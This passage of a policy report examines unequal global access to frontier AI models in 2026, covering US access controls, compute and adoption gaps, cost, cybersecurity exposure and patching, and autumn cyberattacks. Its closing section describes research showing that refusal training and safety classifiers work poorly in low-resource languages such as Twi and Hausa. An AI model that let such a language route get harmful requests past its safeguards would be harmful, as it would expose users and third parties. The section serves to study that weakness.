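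Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argues that the system amounts to licensing. His article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses Anthropic as its main evidence. The executive order says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, but ten days later the government took Anthropic's best products off the market. Every other developer could see what might happen if it declined a request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, adds that nobody outside the process knows which models are covered or whether the framework prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

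Events in September support him. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. The White House issued no public order, and Anthropic seems simply to have agreed. "Licensing" may still be too strong a word for GPT-5.6, which reached the public in under two weeks, but it fits how foreign governments now get the strongest models.

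### Europe, Britain and India

The EU had been trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos since the spring. OpenAI cooperated sooner, offering the European Commission access to its own new model. Anthropic had just declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

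Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. One difficulty was how far the American company would be able to reach into EU systems, heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported. ENISA does not seem to have been using the model yet on 12 June, so it probably lost an offer rather than working access, and Washington caused only part of the delay. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, by which time Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also describes a European plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform should make it easier to trust Europe with these models, but it cannot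 require anyone to provide them.

Britain's institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic cited that work in its defence on 12 June. But three months later, the institute could not examine the next Mythos model. This is a loss for safety because each independent team that tests a model may find a weakness that the others missed.

The order also barred India's response team, CERT-In, and the two Indian outsourcing firms from the newest model, ten days after they had reportedly joined the Mythos programme. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an article in the Indian newsletter Technopolitik, Reddy connects the American rules with AI sovereignty, which roughly means a country's ability to use AI without another government's permission. India was already paying for models of its own, having chosen the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI in April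 2025 to build a national language model, and the June order gave supporters of that effort a much stronger argument. A home-built model would keep offices and call centres running during a cut-off. It would not replace Mythos for CERT-In unless it was nearly as good at finding flaws, and building one that good would cost far more. Open-weight models, which no government can recall, are a cheaper way to prepare for a cut-off.

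### Wealth, alliance or citizenship?

On 12 June, access depended on citizenship. Citizens of Japan, Switzerland and Malawi were treated alike, and neither wealth nor a defence treaty made any difference. When access returned, it went first to organisations based in the United States. Wealth did not help much after that either. In September, according to the Gulf technology site tbreak, customers in the United Arab Emirates could pay for Fable 5.1 like anyone else, but not for Mythos 5.1.

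Being a US ally probably shortened the wait. ENISA got Mythos 5 within about three months, and Anthropic spoke of readmitting its existing foreign partners, none of which are known to be in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. Wealth may also have helped indirectly, since the European Commission could afford months of negotiation and its own testing platform. But this is one agency's experience, and Britain, at least as close an ally, was waiting for Mythos 5.1 in the same month.

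The critics' first premise, that access follows wealth and alliance, therefore needs changing for the newest models. Access to them depended first on being American and far less on being an ally. This makes it harder to describe the problem as rich countries shutting out poor ones, but it strengthens the complaint about who decides, because a Swiss minister had no more say in the June order than a Malawian one.

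### The case for control

One argument for these controls is that a system that finds and exploits software flaws better than nearly all human experts would be valuable to any hostile intelligence service. Mayer Brown has doubts about the law but accepts that the public record gives this concern a factual basis. A ban on only Chinese and Russian customers would be easy to evade, because a spy could open an account through a company in a third country. A ban on all foreign access closes that route, but a spy could still use a front company in Delaware.

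There is also a case for giving the government access first. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that early access lets officials protect Americans and their infrastructure, and that the executive order only standardises what companies already did with trusted defenders. A White House official similarly said that the United States made the request about Britain because it wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners. If allies receive the model after a 30-day review, the delay does them only modest harm. Several critics accept part of this case. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair statutory process, and Conner concedes in an article for the think tank that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

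The June order was a poor example of such a process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government followed no agreed threshold and acted after customers had begun to rely on the model. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export control bureau told Congress in July that there had been no review across government departments. He said the law did not require one. The government was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute does not prove that the order was revenge, but a published standard for every developer would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

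It is also unclear whether the order made anyone safer. If Anthropic's tests were right, a hostile service could have got the same help from a Chinese model. The ban did take a tool away from defenders, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A foreign hospital that has lost its supplier once has good reason to choose one that Washington cannot block, even if the product is somewhat worse.

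Secrecy is the objection that matters most outside the United States. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts security review in principle but objects that the government has not published how it selects who gets early access. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and review by the courts. These changes would help American companies and their customers, but a central bank in Accra has no representative in Congress and would struggle to sue over a model it was never offered. A published rule on which foreign organisations can qualify, with a time limit on the American head start, would help it more. The Diffusion Rule placed strict limits on most of the world, but governments could look up which tier they were in.

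## How do price and infrastructure limit use in poorer countries?

Since July 2026, a hospital in Lima has been able to buy Fable on the same terms as a hospital in Boston. The Lima hospital still needs the money, working computers, a reliable internet connection and staff who know how to use its answers. These limits affect far more people than vetting or export rules do, and they apply even when no company or government has refused anyone access.

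### Where the computers are

In 2025, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (large groups of chips that work together as one machine), China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. These figures come from the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, but its 40 scientists serve in a personal capacity, so the findings are theirs and not the UN's.

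The gap per person is even larger. The United States has about 340 million people, while more than six billion live outside both it and China. The United States has well over a hundred times as much of this computing power per person as those other countries. The 10 per cent includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so the share in poorer countries must be smaller still. The count excludes secret clusters and everything below the top 500, but these would have to be enormous to change this conclusion.

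A country can use AI without a domestic computing cluster, and renting computing power abroad is often sensible for a small country. But when chips are scarce, their owner decides whose requests come first, and the government of the country where the chips are located can order the owner to stop serving foreign customers. The United Nations panel argues that countries increasingly need computing power within their borders for autonomy, bargaining power and national security.

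Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues have mapped the AI chips that the big cloud companies rent out. They call countries "Compute North" if they host chips suited to training advanced models, "Compute South" if their chips are better suited to running trained models, and "Compute Deserts" if they have none. The labels depend on chips rather than income, so a rich country can belong to the Compute South. A hospital in a Compute South country could run a model on patient records without sending the records abroad, and local courts would have some power over the machines. A local company that wanted to train a competing model would probably have to rent chips in another country. Few have done so. By the panel's count, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions everywhere else 13.

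### Who uses AI

AI use has spread much further than the machines that run it. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request, such as chatbots) in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the Global South. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives figures for the periods before and after. The newest figures, which Microsoft released in September, come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

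| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the gap has grown in percentage points. But the ratio of use in the North to use in the South has hardly changed, because use grew by about 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South over the whole period.

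Most AI users already live in the South. Worldwide, 18.8 per cent of working-age people used AI from April to June, much closer to the Southern figure than the Northern one. This implies that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the countries Microsoft counts as the South, which must include China, so about two-thirds of all users would live there.

Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised usage data from its own products. It works out what share of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product during the period, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. These adjustments matter more where most people go online by phone and few own a Windows computer, so the figures for poorer countries are probably less reliable. The measure also counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who used AI all day, and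 it cannot distinguish people using a frontier model from those using a capped free plan.

Income does not explain all the variation in AI use between countries. IT之家 reports that 64.3 per cent of working-age people in Singapore used generative AI between April and June, compared with 33.0 per cent in the United States and 24.7 per cent in Japan. Most Japanese people could presumably afford a chatbot. Some people choose not to use AI. Microsoft thinks that use in Japan grew partly because models got better at Japanese.

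### Electricity, connections and devices

According to Microsoft, about 89 per cent of people in the Global South have electricity, 66 per cent use the internet and 48 per cent have basic digital skills. In the Global North, the figures are 98, 90 and 70 per cent. The gaps in internet use and digital skills are therefore larger than the gap in electricity.

A rough calculation suggests that more than half of the gap in AI use between the North and the South comes from people being offline. In early 2026, the rate of AI use was 79 per cent higher in the North. Dividing each rate by the share of people online gives about 31 per cent of internet users in the North and 23 per cent in the South, which reduces the North's lead to about 30 per cent. Among people with basic digital skills, the lead is about 23 per cent. However, the calculation is partly circular because Microsoft uses internet access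 to estimate AI use, and it mixes figures from different years and age groups.

The electricity figure probably understates the problem, since a household can have a connection and still lose power every evening. A person using a hosted model needs only enough power to charge a phone, because the heavy computing happens in a distant data centre. A country needs a large, steady supply to host a data centre, and the United Nations panel lists reliable energy among the conditions for attracting private investment.

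A person's device also limits what they can do with a model. A cheap phone is enough to translate a letter or ask about a child's fever, and text uses little mobile data, though voice calls and uploaded files use more. Checking a large program for security flaws usually takes a computer and a stable connection, so someone with only a phone would be limited mostly to chat even if they paid for the best model.

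These problems tend to occur together in poorer countries. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap widened sharply where annual economic output per person was below $20,000. In some of the least developed countries, fewer than 10 per cent of working-age people used AI. Microsoft estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use it: electricity, an internet connection and computing power.

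Training is a separate problem. The United Nations panel reports that around a third of teachers used AI in 2024 and about 40 per cent had received training on it. Those who did not use it most often said they lacked the knowledge and skills. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said when launching the report that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist", according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

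### What frontier use costs

Costs rise quickly with heavier use. At Fable 5.1's prices, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs 3.5 cents. The large job from the first section, with a million tokens of input, costs $15, or $37.50 on Mythos Preview. The table compares these costs for people earning $1,000, $10,000 and $60,000 a year, which are illustrative incomes, not national averages.

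| Use | Cost per year | Share of $1,000 | Share of $10,000 | Share of $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short questions a day, Fable 5.1 | $128 | 13% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| One large job a week, Fable 5.1 | $780 | 78% | 7.8% | 1.3% |
| One large job a week, Mythos Preview | $1,950 | 195% | 20% | 3.3% |
| Ten large jobs a week, Fable 5.1 | $7,800 | 780% | 78% | 13% |

A person earning $10,000 can easily afford the questions and could perhaps justify one large job a week. For a person earning $1,000, the questions alone cost more than a month's income. Most people would use a free plan or a cheaper model for questions, so the first row exaggerates the barrier to casual use. The other rows are more realistic for anyone who needs a frontier model for substantial work.

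Paying $15 for AI to do a job is a bargain for an employer if it replaces $500 of an accountant's time, but a waste of money where a good accountant would do the same work for $10. Low wages therefore make AI a worse buy for work that local people can already do. The case for paying for AI is much stronger where there is nobody to hire, as in a district with no radiologist.

### Unequal agents

Large jobs matter more as companies sell AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) examines the differences in power and outcomes that may result from unequal access to agents. It divides the problem into availability, quality and quantity.

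Availability means that a person can use at least one agent. A company has to offer the agent in their country, the law has to allow its use, and the infrastructure needed to use it has to exist. Until September 2026, Claude was not available in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The person also has to be able to afford the agent and use it in a language they know.

An agent's quality covers how well it reasons, how fast and reliably it works, how it behaves towards others and which outside tools it can use. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tool use to matter most for inequality. An agent that understands a customs form but cannot log in to the customs website can only give advice. Limited access to tools could hold back users in poorer countries even if they had the best model, because an agent can do little with a land registry that exists only on paper.

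Quantity is how many agents somebody can run. A company with a hundred agents can try a hundred approaches to a problem at once. The benefit shrinks if the agents are nearly identical, because they tend to repeat each other's work. A varied group of weaker agents can sometimes outperform a single stronger one, so poorer users can partly work around the quality gap, but they still have to pay for every agent in the group, as the last row of the table suggests.

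Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. One person can delegate work to many agents at once, and agents can compete directly against each other. Suppose an Ethiopian coffee cooperative with one free AI assistant negotiates with a large European buyer that has fifty agents. The assistant helps the cooperative read the contract, while the buyer's agents compare suppliers, predict the harvest and try out different offers. The cooperative may understand the contract better than it did before it had AI, but still get a lower price because the buyer has gained more from AI.

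Cheap agents could also help the cooperative by giving it legal and market advice that only large companies could once afford. Sharp and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and they note that the evidence on AI's effects at work is mixed and mostly predates agents. The framework can help identify who might gain or lose, but it does not show that agents have already made poorer countries worse off.

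### Why falling prices only partly help

The strongest reason for optimism is that AI is getting cheaper very quickly. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the price was falling 13-fold a year. This refers to the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. A job that costs *P* today would cost *P*/13 after one year and *P*/13² after two. The time *t* for a hundredfold fall comes from solving 13^*t* = 100:

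*t* = ln 100 / ln 13 ≈ 4.61 / 2.56 ≈ 1.8 years

If that rate continued, the weekly Fable job in the table would cost $7.80 a year by the middle of 2028 instead of $780. The person on $1,000 would then spend less than 1 per cent of their income on it.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in price, of five- to tenfold a year, so the same hundredfold drop would take two to three years. The rate also depends on the task. The paper cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems from one mathematics test fell 24.5-fold a year, while on another it fell only 3.2-fold. Even at 3.2-fold a year, a hundredfold drop would take just under four years and would be a large gain for a poor country.

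But these estimates hold performance fixed. By the time today's large job costs 15 cents, the newest models will be able to do things that today's cannot, and their developers can charge more for them. *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the improvement in the best models has come from models that cost more to run. A buyer who can afford only 15 cents a job will still be using the equivalent of a 2026 model.

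Many uses of AI don't require a frontier model. The United Nations panel describes an AI screening programme in India that has checked more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The programme saved the sight of thousands of patients because a care network already existed to treat them. Those patients needed an accurate test and a clinic, and the existence of a better model elsewhere made no difference to them. Small, specialised models can do this kind of work at low cost. Open-weight models also help. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best ones that fit on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier.

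An old model is much less useful against an opponent with a new one. The coffee cooperative has this problem, and so does a bank whose attackers can use better tools than its security team. Even if prices fall a hundredfold two years later, they may already have been harmed by then.

Cheaper models don't lower the cost of mobile data or phones. Suppose somebody spends $100 a year on AI and another $100 on mobile data. If the price of AI falls a hundredfold, the total only drops from $200 to $101. After that, cheaper data or a cheaper phone would help far more than another cut in the price of AI.

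### Free and cheap offers

AI companies have given many Indian users free temporary subscriptions to paid plans. These offers give a better tutor to students who could never justify a monthly fee, and they let shopkeepers find out whether AI is worth paying for. Sharp and colleagues point to ChatGPT's rapid growth in low- and middle-income countries as a sign that people readily take up AI when they can use it in ordinary language.

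They also explain that companies make cheap offers to build a base of users, some of whom will later pay for something better. They expect access to basic systems to be broad, but the most valuable uses to remain unequal. In the table, a free plan would remove most or all of the cost of ten questions a day, but much less of the cost of ten large jobs a week, because every job uses computing time that somebody has to pay for.

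Temporary offers are also risky for people who come to depend on them. Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer alternatives to rely more heavily on agents, which makes an interruption or a drop in quality worse for them. A school that plans its lessons around a free year needs money for the second year, or it must start again with a weaker tool. It could plan more easily if it knew the renewal price in advance.

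India, unlike most poorer countries, has so many potential customers that a company can give away millions of subscriptions and hope to earn the money back later. Malawi is a much smaller market with lower incomes, so companies have less reason to make the same offer there. Free subscriptions also reach only people who are already online.

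## Who is exposed when only some defenders get the strongest models?

The critics' second premise is that people without access to frontier models still bear the risks. For example, people who never use AI can lose money when someone uses it to break into their bank. Computer security is the best place to test this premise, because software companies count the flaws they fix and some regulators count break-ins. It also allows a harder test of whether lacking access makes the risk worse.

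### The defensive head start

A defensive head start is the time defenders have with a capability before attackers obtain a comparable one. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to create one. An organisation benefits only if repairs reach its own systems before the head start ends. For one flaw in one system, the time at risk is:

exposure window = max(0, *P* − *A*)

*P* is the date the organisation patches the flaw, and *A* is the date attackers gain a capability comparable to the defenders'. If the patch comes first, the window is zero.

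The following illustrative example starts in April 2026 (month 0), when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and assumes that attackers catch up in December (month 8).

- A large software company gets the model at once and patches its products by month 3. It has no exposure window.
- A hospital in Accra uses the same company's software but never gets the model. It is slow to update and installs the company's patch at month 7. It has no window either.
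- A tax office runs software that a local firm wrote for it, and nobody with the model has looked at that code. The office gets access at month 8, spends six months finding and repairing flaws, and finishes at month 14. It is exposed for six months.

The hospital and the tax office were both outsiders, but somebody else repaired the hospital's software. Splitting *P* into the date of access, *G*, and the time that repairs take, *R*, shows what would have helped the tax office:

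exposure window = max(0, *G* + *R* − *A*)

If the office gets the model at the same time as attackers, *G* equals *A* and the window is *R*. A longer head start for other people would delay the office's six dangerous months but not shorten them. Getting access two months earlier or finishing the repairs two months faster would cut the window to four months. If the office had gotten access at month 2, it would have had no window.

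The table shows how the results change if attackers catch up sooner or if the developer sells the model to everyone on the first day.

| Organisation | Attackers catch up at month 8 | Attackers catch up at month 2 | Everyone gets the model at month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | None | 1 month | 3 months |
| Hospital with shared software | None | 5 months | 7 months |
| Tax office with local software | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |

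In the last column, the tax office starts its repairs immediately and finishes at month 6, but attackers have the model the whole time. In this example, restricted release saves the hospital seven months of exposure compared with general release, but the tax office is exposed for six months either way. This is a good argument for restricting release and for giving the tax office vetted access, the only arrangement here that also protects that office.

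The example leaves a lot out. It measures time rather than damage, and it ignores differences between attackers, though an intelligence service might catch up long before a criminal gang does. The date *A* also differs between flaws, since attackers could already find many of them with older tools.

### Repairs to shared software

The hospital's result depends on the software company fixing its products. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its staff and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release.

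Firefox is free, so a user in Malawi who installs version 150 gets the same 271 repairs as one in California. Other repairs spread through less familiar software. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a set of video tools built into many other programs, and several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. The maintainers had patched these flaws by the time Anthropic announced the model. So the main reply to the critics, that restricting access also protects the people it excludes, is true for at least some widely used software.

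Progress was much slower in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. It had run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 of them, with these results by 22 May:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
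| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include 175 unchecked reports, because some maintainers asked to see findings straight away. Only 14 per cent of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic said progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity* (2026) gave a lower proportion, 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws, though that count seems to include less serious ones.

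The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Industry convention explains part of this, because maintainers get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of that time had not passed. Publishing an unrepaired flaw would also put the hospital in Accra at more risk. But Anthropic could release more figures, such as how long patches take to reach users in different regions, without describing any flaw. These would help settle whether outsiders benefit.

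Anthropic's spending was also uneven, with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in cash for open-source security organisations. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws, so the gap between support for finding flaws and support for fixing them is smaller than these figures suggest. Still, a volunteer maintainer with 40 new bug reports may need a paid colleague to help fix them more than another scan.

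Patching did speed up later in the year. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), on vendors fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Horne credited AI in general, so Glasswing may be only partly responsible.

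### Between the patch and the user

A patch protects people only after they install it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library now has a fix, but the maker of a router that uses the library may need to issue its own update, which the router's owner then has to install. A clinic with an old router whose maker has gone out of business may never get the fix.

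Slow updating can also be more dangerous than the example suggests, because researchers conventionally publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after the patch comes out. If the software company patches at month 3, the details appear at about month 4.5. Attackers then no longer need a strong model to find the flaw, and they would have about two and a half months to use it before the hospital installs the patch at month 7. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, report that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known use in an attack has shortened markedly in recent years.

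So the benefit of somebody else's repairs depends heavily on local maintenance. Automatic updates would bring the hospital's window back to zero even if access to Mythos stayed the same. But many hospitals are wary of automatic updates because one can break a program that staff need that morning.

### Software that nobody else repairs

Obscurity used to give local software some protection. A foreign criminal had little reason to study one country's tax system, especially if the manuals were in a language that few outsiders read. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* reported in October that AI had removed the language barrier that once made Japanese companies difficult targets. A ministry that works in Amharic or Khmer could lose the same protection, although current models are probably better at Japanese than at either.

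Ageing and specialised software is also losing the protection it had from being written in programming languages that few human attackers know. Adrian and colleagues explain that AI can find weaknesses in such code. In May the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) said that closed financial software still had the advantage of being harder to target than open-source code, but that this advantage was likely to erode quickly.

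It is less clear that Mythos would have saved the tax office. If patching is the bottleneck, access could leave a small team with a long list of flaws and too little time to fix them all. Suppose four programmers learn of 400 serious flaws, and each flaw takes one programmer two working days to fix. The team would need 200 working days, most of a year, to fix them all. Early access would still help them fix the worst flaws first, but attackers could exploit many of the others before they were fixed.

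Two reasons weaken this objection. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches as well as find flaws, so access can shorten *R* as well as bring *G* forward. Organisations repairing their own code also don't have to wait for volunteers. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model.

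The second point also weakens the complaint about Mythos, because the tax office could have started in May with a weaker model instead of waiting until month 8. Anthropic says that generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, although they miss the most sophisticated ones. But Claude Security was open only to enterprise customers, and the office would still have needed programmers who could judge whether the suggested fixes were right. For many public bodies in poor countries, I suspect—

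though it would be hard to prove—that two such programmers would reduce the risk more than a place on Anthropic's list.

### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. That puts the arrival of these models between December 2026 and June 2027, or months 8 to 14 in the example. The tax office's six-month window assumes the early end of the forecast. At the late end, the office would finish its repairs just in time.

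At least one rival was faster. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, describe OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, as comparable to Mythos Preview. Attackers did not necessarily catch up in April, because OpenAI's safeguards restricted their access to the model's full abilities. The important date is when attackers can use such a model freely, which is much harder to observe than a product launch.

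Defenders also need a new head start with each stronger model, because it may find flaws that the previous one could not. On 1 December the NCSC warned of another large advance after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to patch within hours. An office that needs six months for repairs cannot patch that quickly.

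### The attacks of autumn 2026

For most of the year, officials saw far more patches than attacks. As late as 3 November, British experts had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) CISA, the American cyber agency, had responded to "numerous" such attacks (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

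Japan has published the most detailed figures. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 in each month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because the count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms.

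However, some of these reports stem from the same attack. When an attacker breaks into a shared online service, every company that uses it may have to file a report. One attack on a Japanese customer-data service in November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). Shared software can therefore spread harm as well as repairs. Many of the October breaches probably involved AI, but the regulator's totals don't count those separately.

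The autumn attacks support the premise that people without frontier models bear the risks of AI, but they are poor evidence that exclusion from Mythos was to blame. The NCSC found that attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Attackers could already exploit weaknesses like these before Glasswing could help, and the exposure window had been open ever since.

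Japan's experience also suggests that a whole country isn't protected just because a few of its organisations have access. In June it was on the Financial Times' list of countries with Mythos users, yet hundreds of its companies reported breaches in October. There might have been more breaches without Glasswing's patches, but we can't tell from the totals.

At least one known case involves a middle-income country that was not on the June list. Happe and colleagues report that somebody used a freely available AI hacking system to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance. This shows that attackers don't limit themselves to rich countries, but it doesn't show that access to Mythos would have protected the ministry.

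Happe and colleagues expect AI to favour attackers in the short term but think it could eventually give many more defenders access to security testing. A town council that could never afford a human tester might be able to afford an automated one. It would gain the most if it could test its systems before attackers did.

### Capacity and losses in poorer countries

The IMF warned in May that emerging and developing economies "may be disproportionately exposed" because they often have fewer resources and attackers may look for weaker defences. Adrian and colleagues similarly describe a widening "global security divide". These predictions are reasonable, but the IMF's May article gives no figures for losses in poorer countries. Anthropic's estimate that cybercrime costs around $500 billion a year covers the whole world, and the company acknowledges that the cost is hard to estimate.

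Countries' capacity to defend themselves is better documented. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, publishes a Global Cybersecurity Index that compares countries' laws, technical measures, institutions, training and cooperation. In the 2024 edition, 105 countries had expanded their digital services but still needed to build security into them, according to IT-Online. Many countries in every region were short of skills, staff, equipment and money. Telefónica's *Cybersecurity* reports that 139 countries had an active national team for responding to computer attacks, which leaves more than 50 without one.

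Africa had improved more than any other region since 2021, and the least developed countries were making gains from a low starting point, according to TelecomDrive. But the ITU designed the index to measure commitment to security, so a country can score points for a strategy or a law without patching its computers any faster. The 2024 edition also predates Mythos, and the next is due in late 2027, according to the ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index*.

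To apply the exposure formula to real data, researchers would need to know how long hospitals, banks and ministries in each country take to install a patch, and how much of their software is local. Comparing losses between countries would also require similar reporting rules. Japanese companies have to report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it, which is why the October surge was visible so quickly. More than 90 per cent of the countries in the ITU's index have, or are preparing, at least one rule on data protection, privacy or breach notification. Such a rule produces useful figures only if companies notice break-ins and a regulator collects the reports, so a country where neither happens could have had a similar surge in October without anyone knowing.

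## Do AI safeguards work equally well across languages and countries?

A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Twi, so a clerk in Accra and a clerk in London can pay the same price for the same model and get different protection. Unlike the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, which could hurt people who had never used AI, weak safeguards mostly affect people who use it, so wider access alone would expose more people to them.

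OpenAI had just paused training on a model over safety concerns when Chandran (2026) raised this problem in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*, an article in Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West. According to Jordan News' summary of the article, *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (2026), safety work still focuses mainly on the needs of wealthier, English-speaking countries.

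### Why a safeguard can fail in another language

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with the answers it should give. Many also run a classifier, a second model that scores messages for harm and blocks those above a cut-off. Both methods depend on examples, most of which are in English. People speak more than 7,000 languages, according to *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), from the research group Cohere Labs. Most have little text online, let alone labelled examples of threats or scams.

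Machine translation supplies some of the missing safety data in languages other than English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that two classifiers, one covering 17 languages and the other 119, get their non-English data largely from machine translation of English safety data. But translated data contains the threats that English speakers make, so it won't include a slur used in only one Kenyan county or the local nickname for a loan scam. The number of languages listed on a product page is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter works in any of them.

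A model can also understand a harmful request without refusing it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines models' internal activity in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, which are called "low-resource" because they have little digital text, however many people speak them. The researchers looked for the pattern of activity that accompanies a refusal in English. For most combinations of model and language, harmful requests produced less than 10 per cent of that signal. Yet word-for-word translations and versions rewritten for a local setting produced almost identical internal activity, which suggests that the models had understood the meaning but had not connected it to refusing. A weak signal does not necessarily lead to a harmful answer, because a model might refuse in Hausa through some other internal pattern, or write nonsense.

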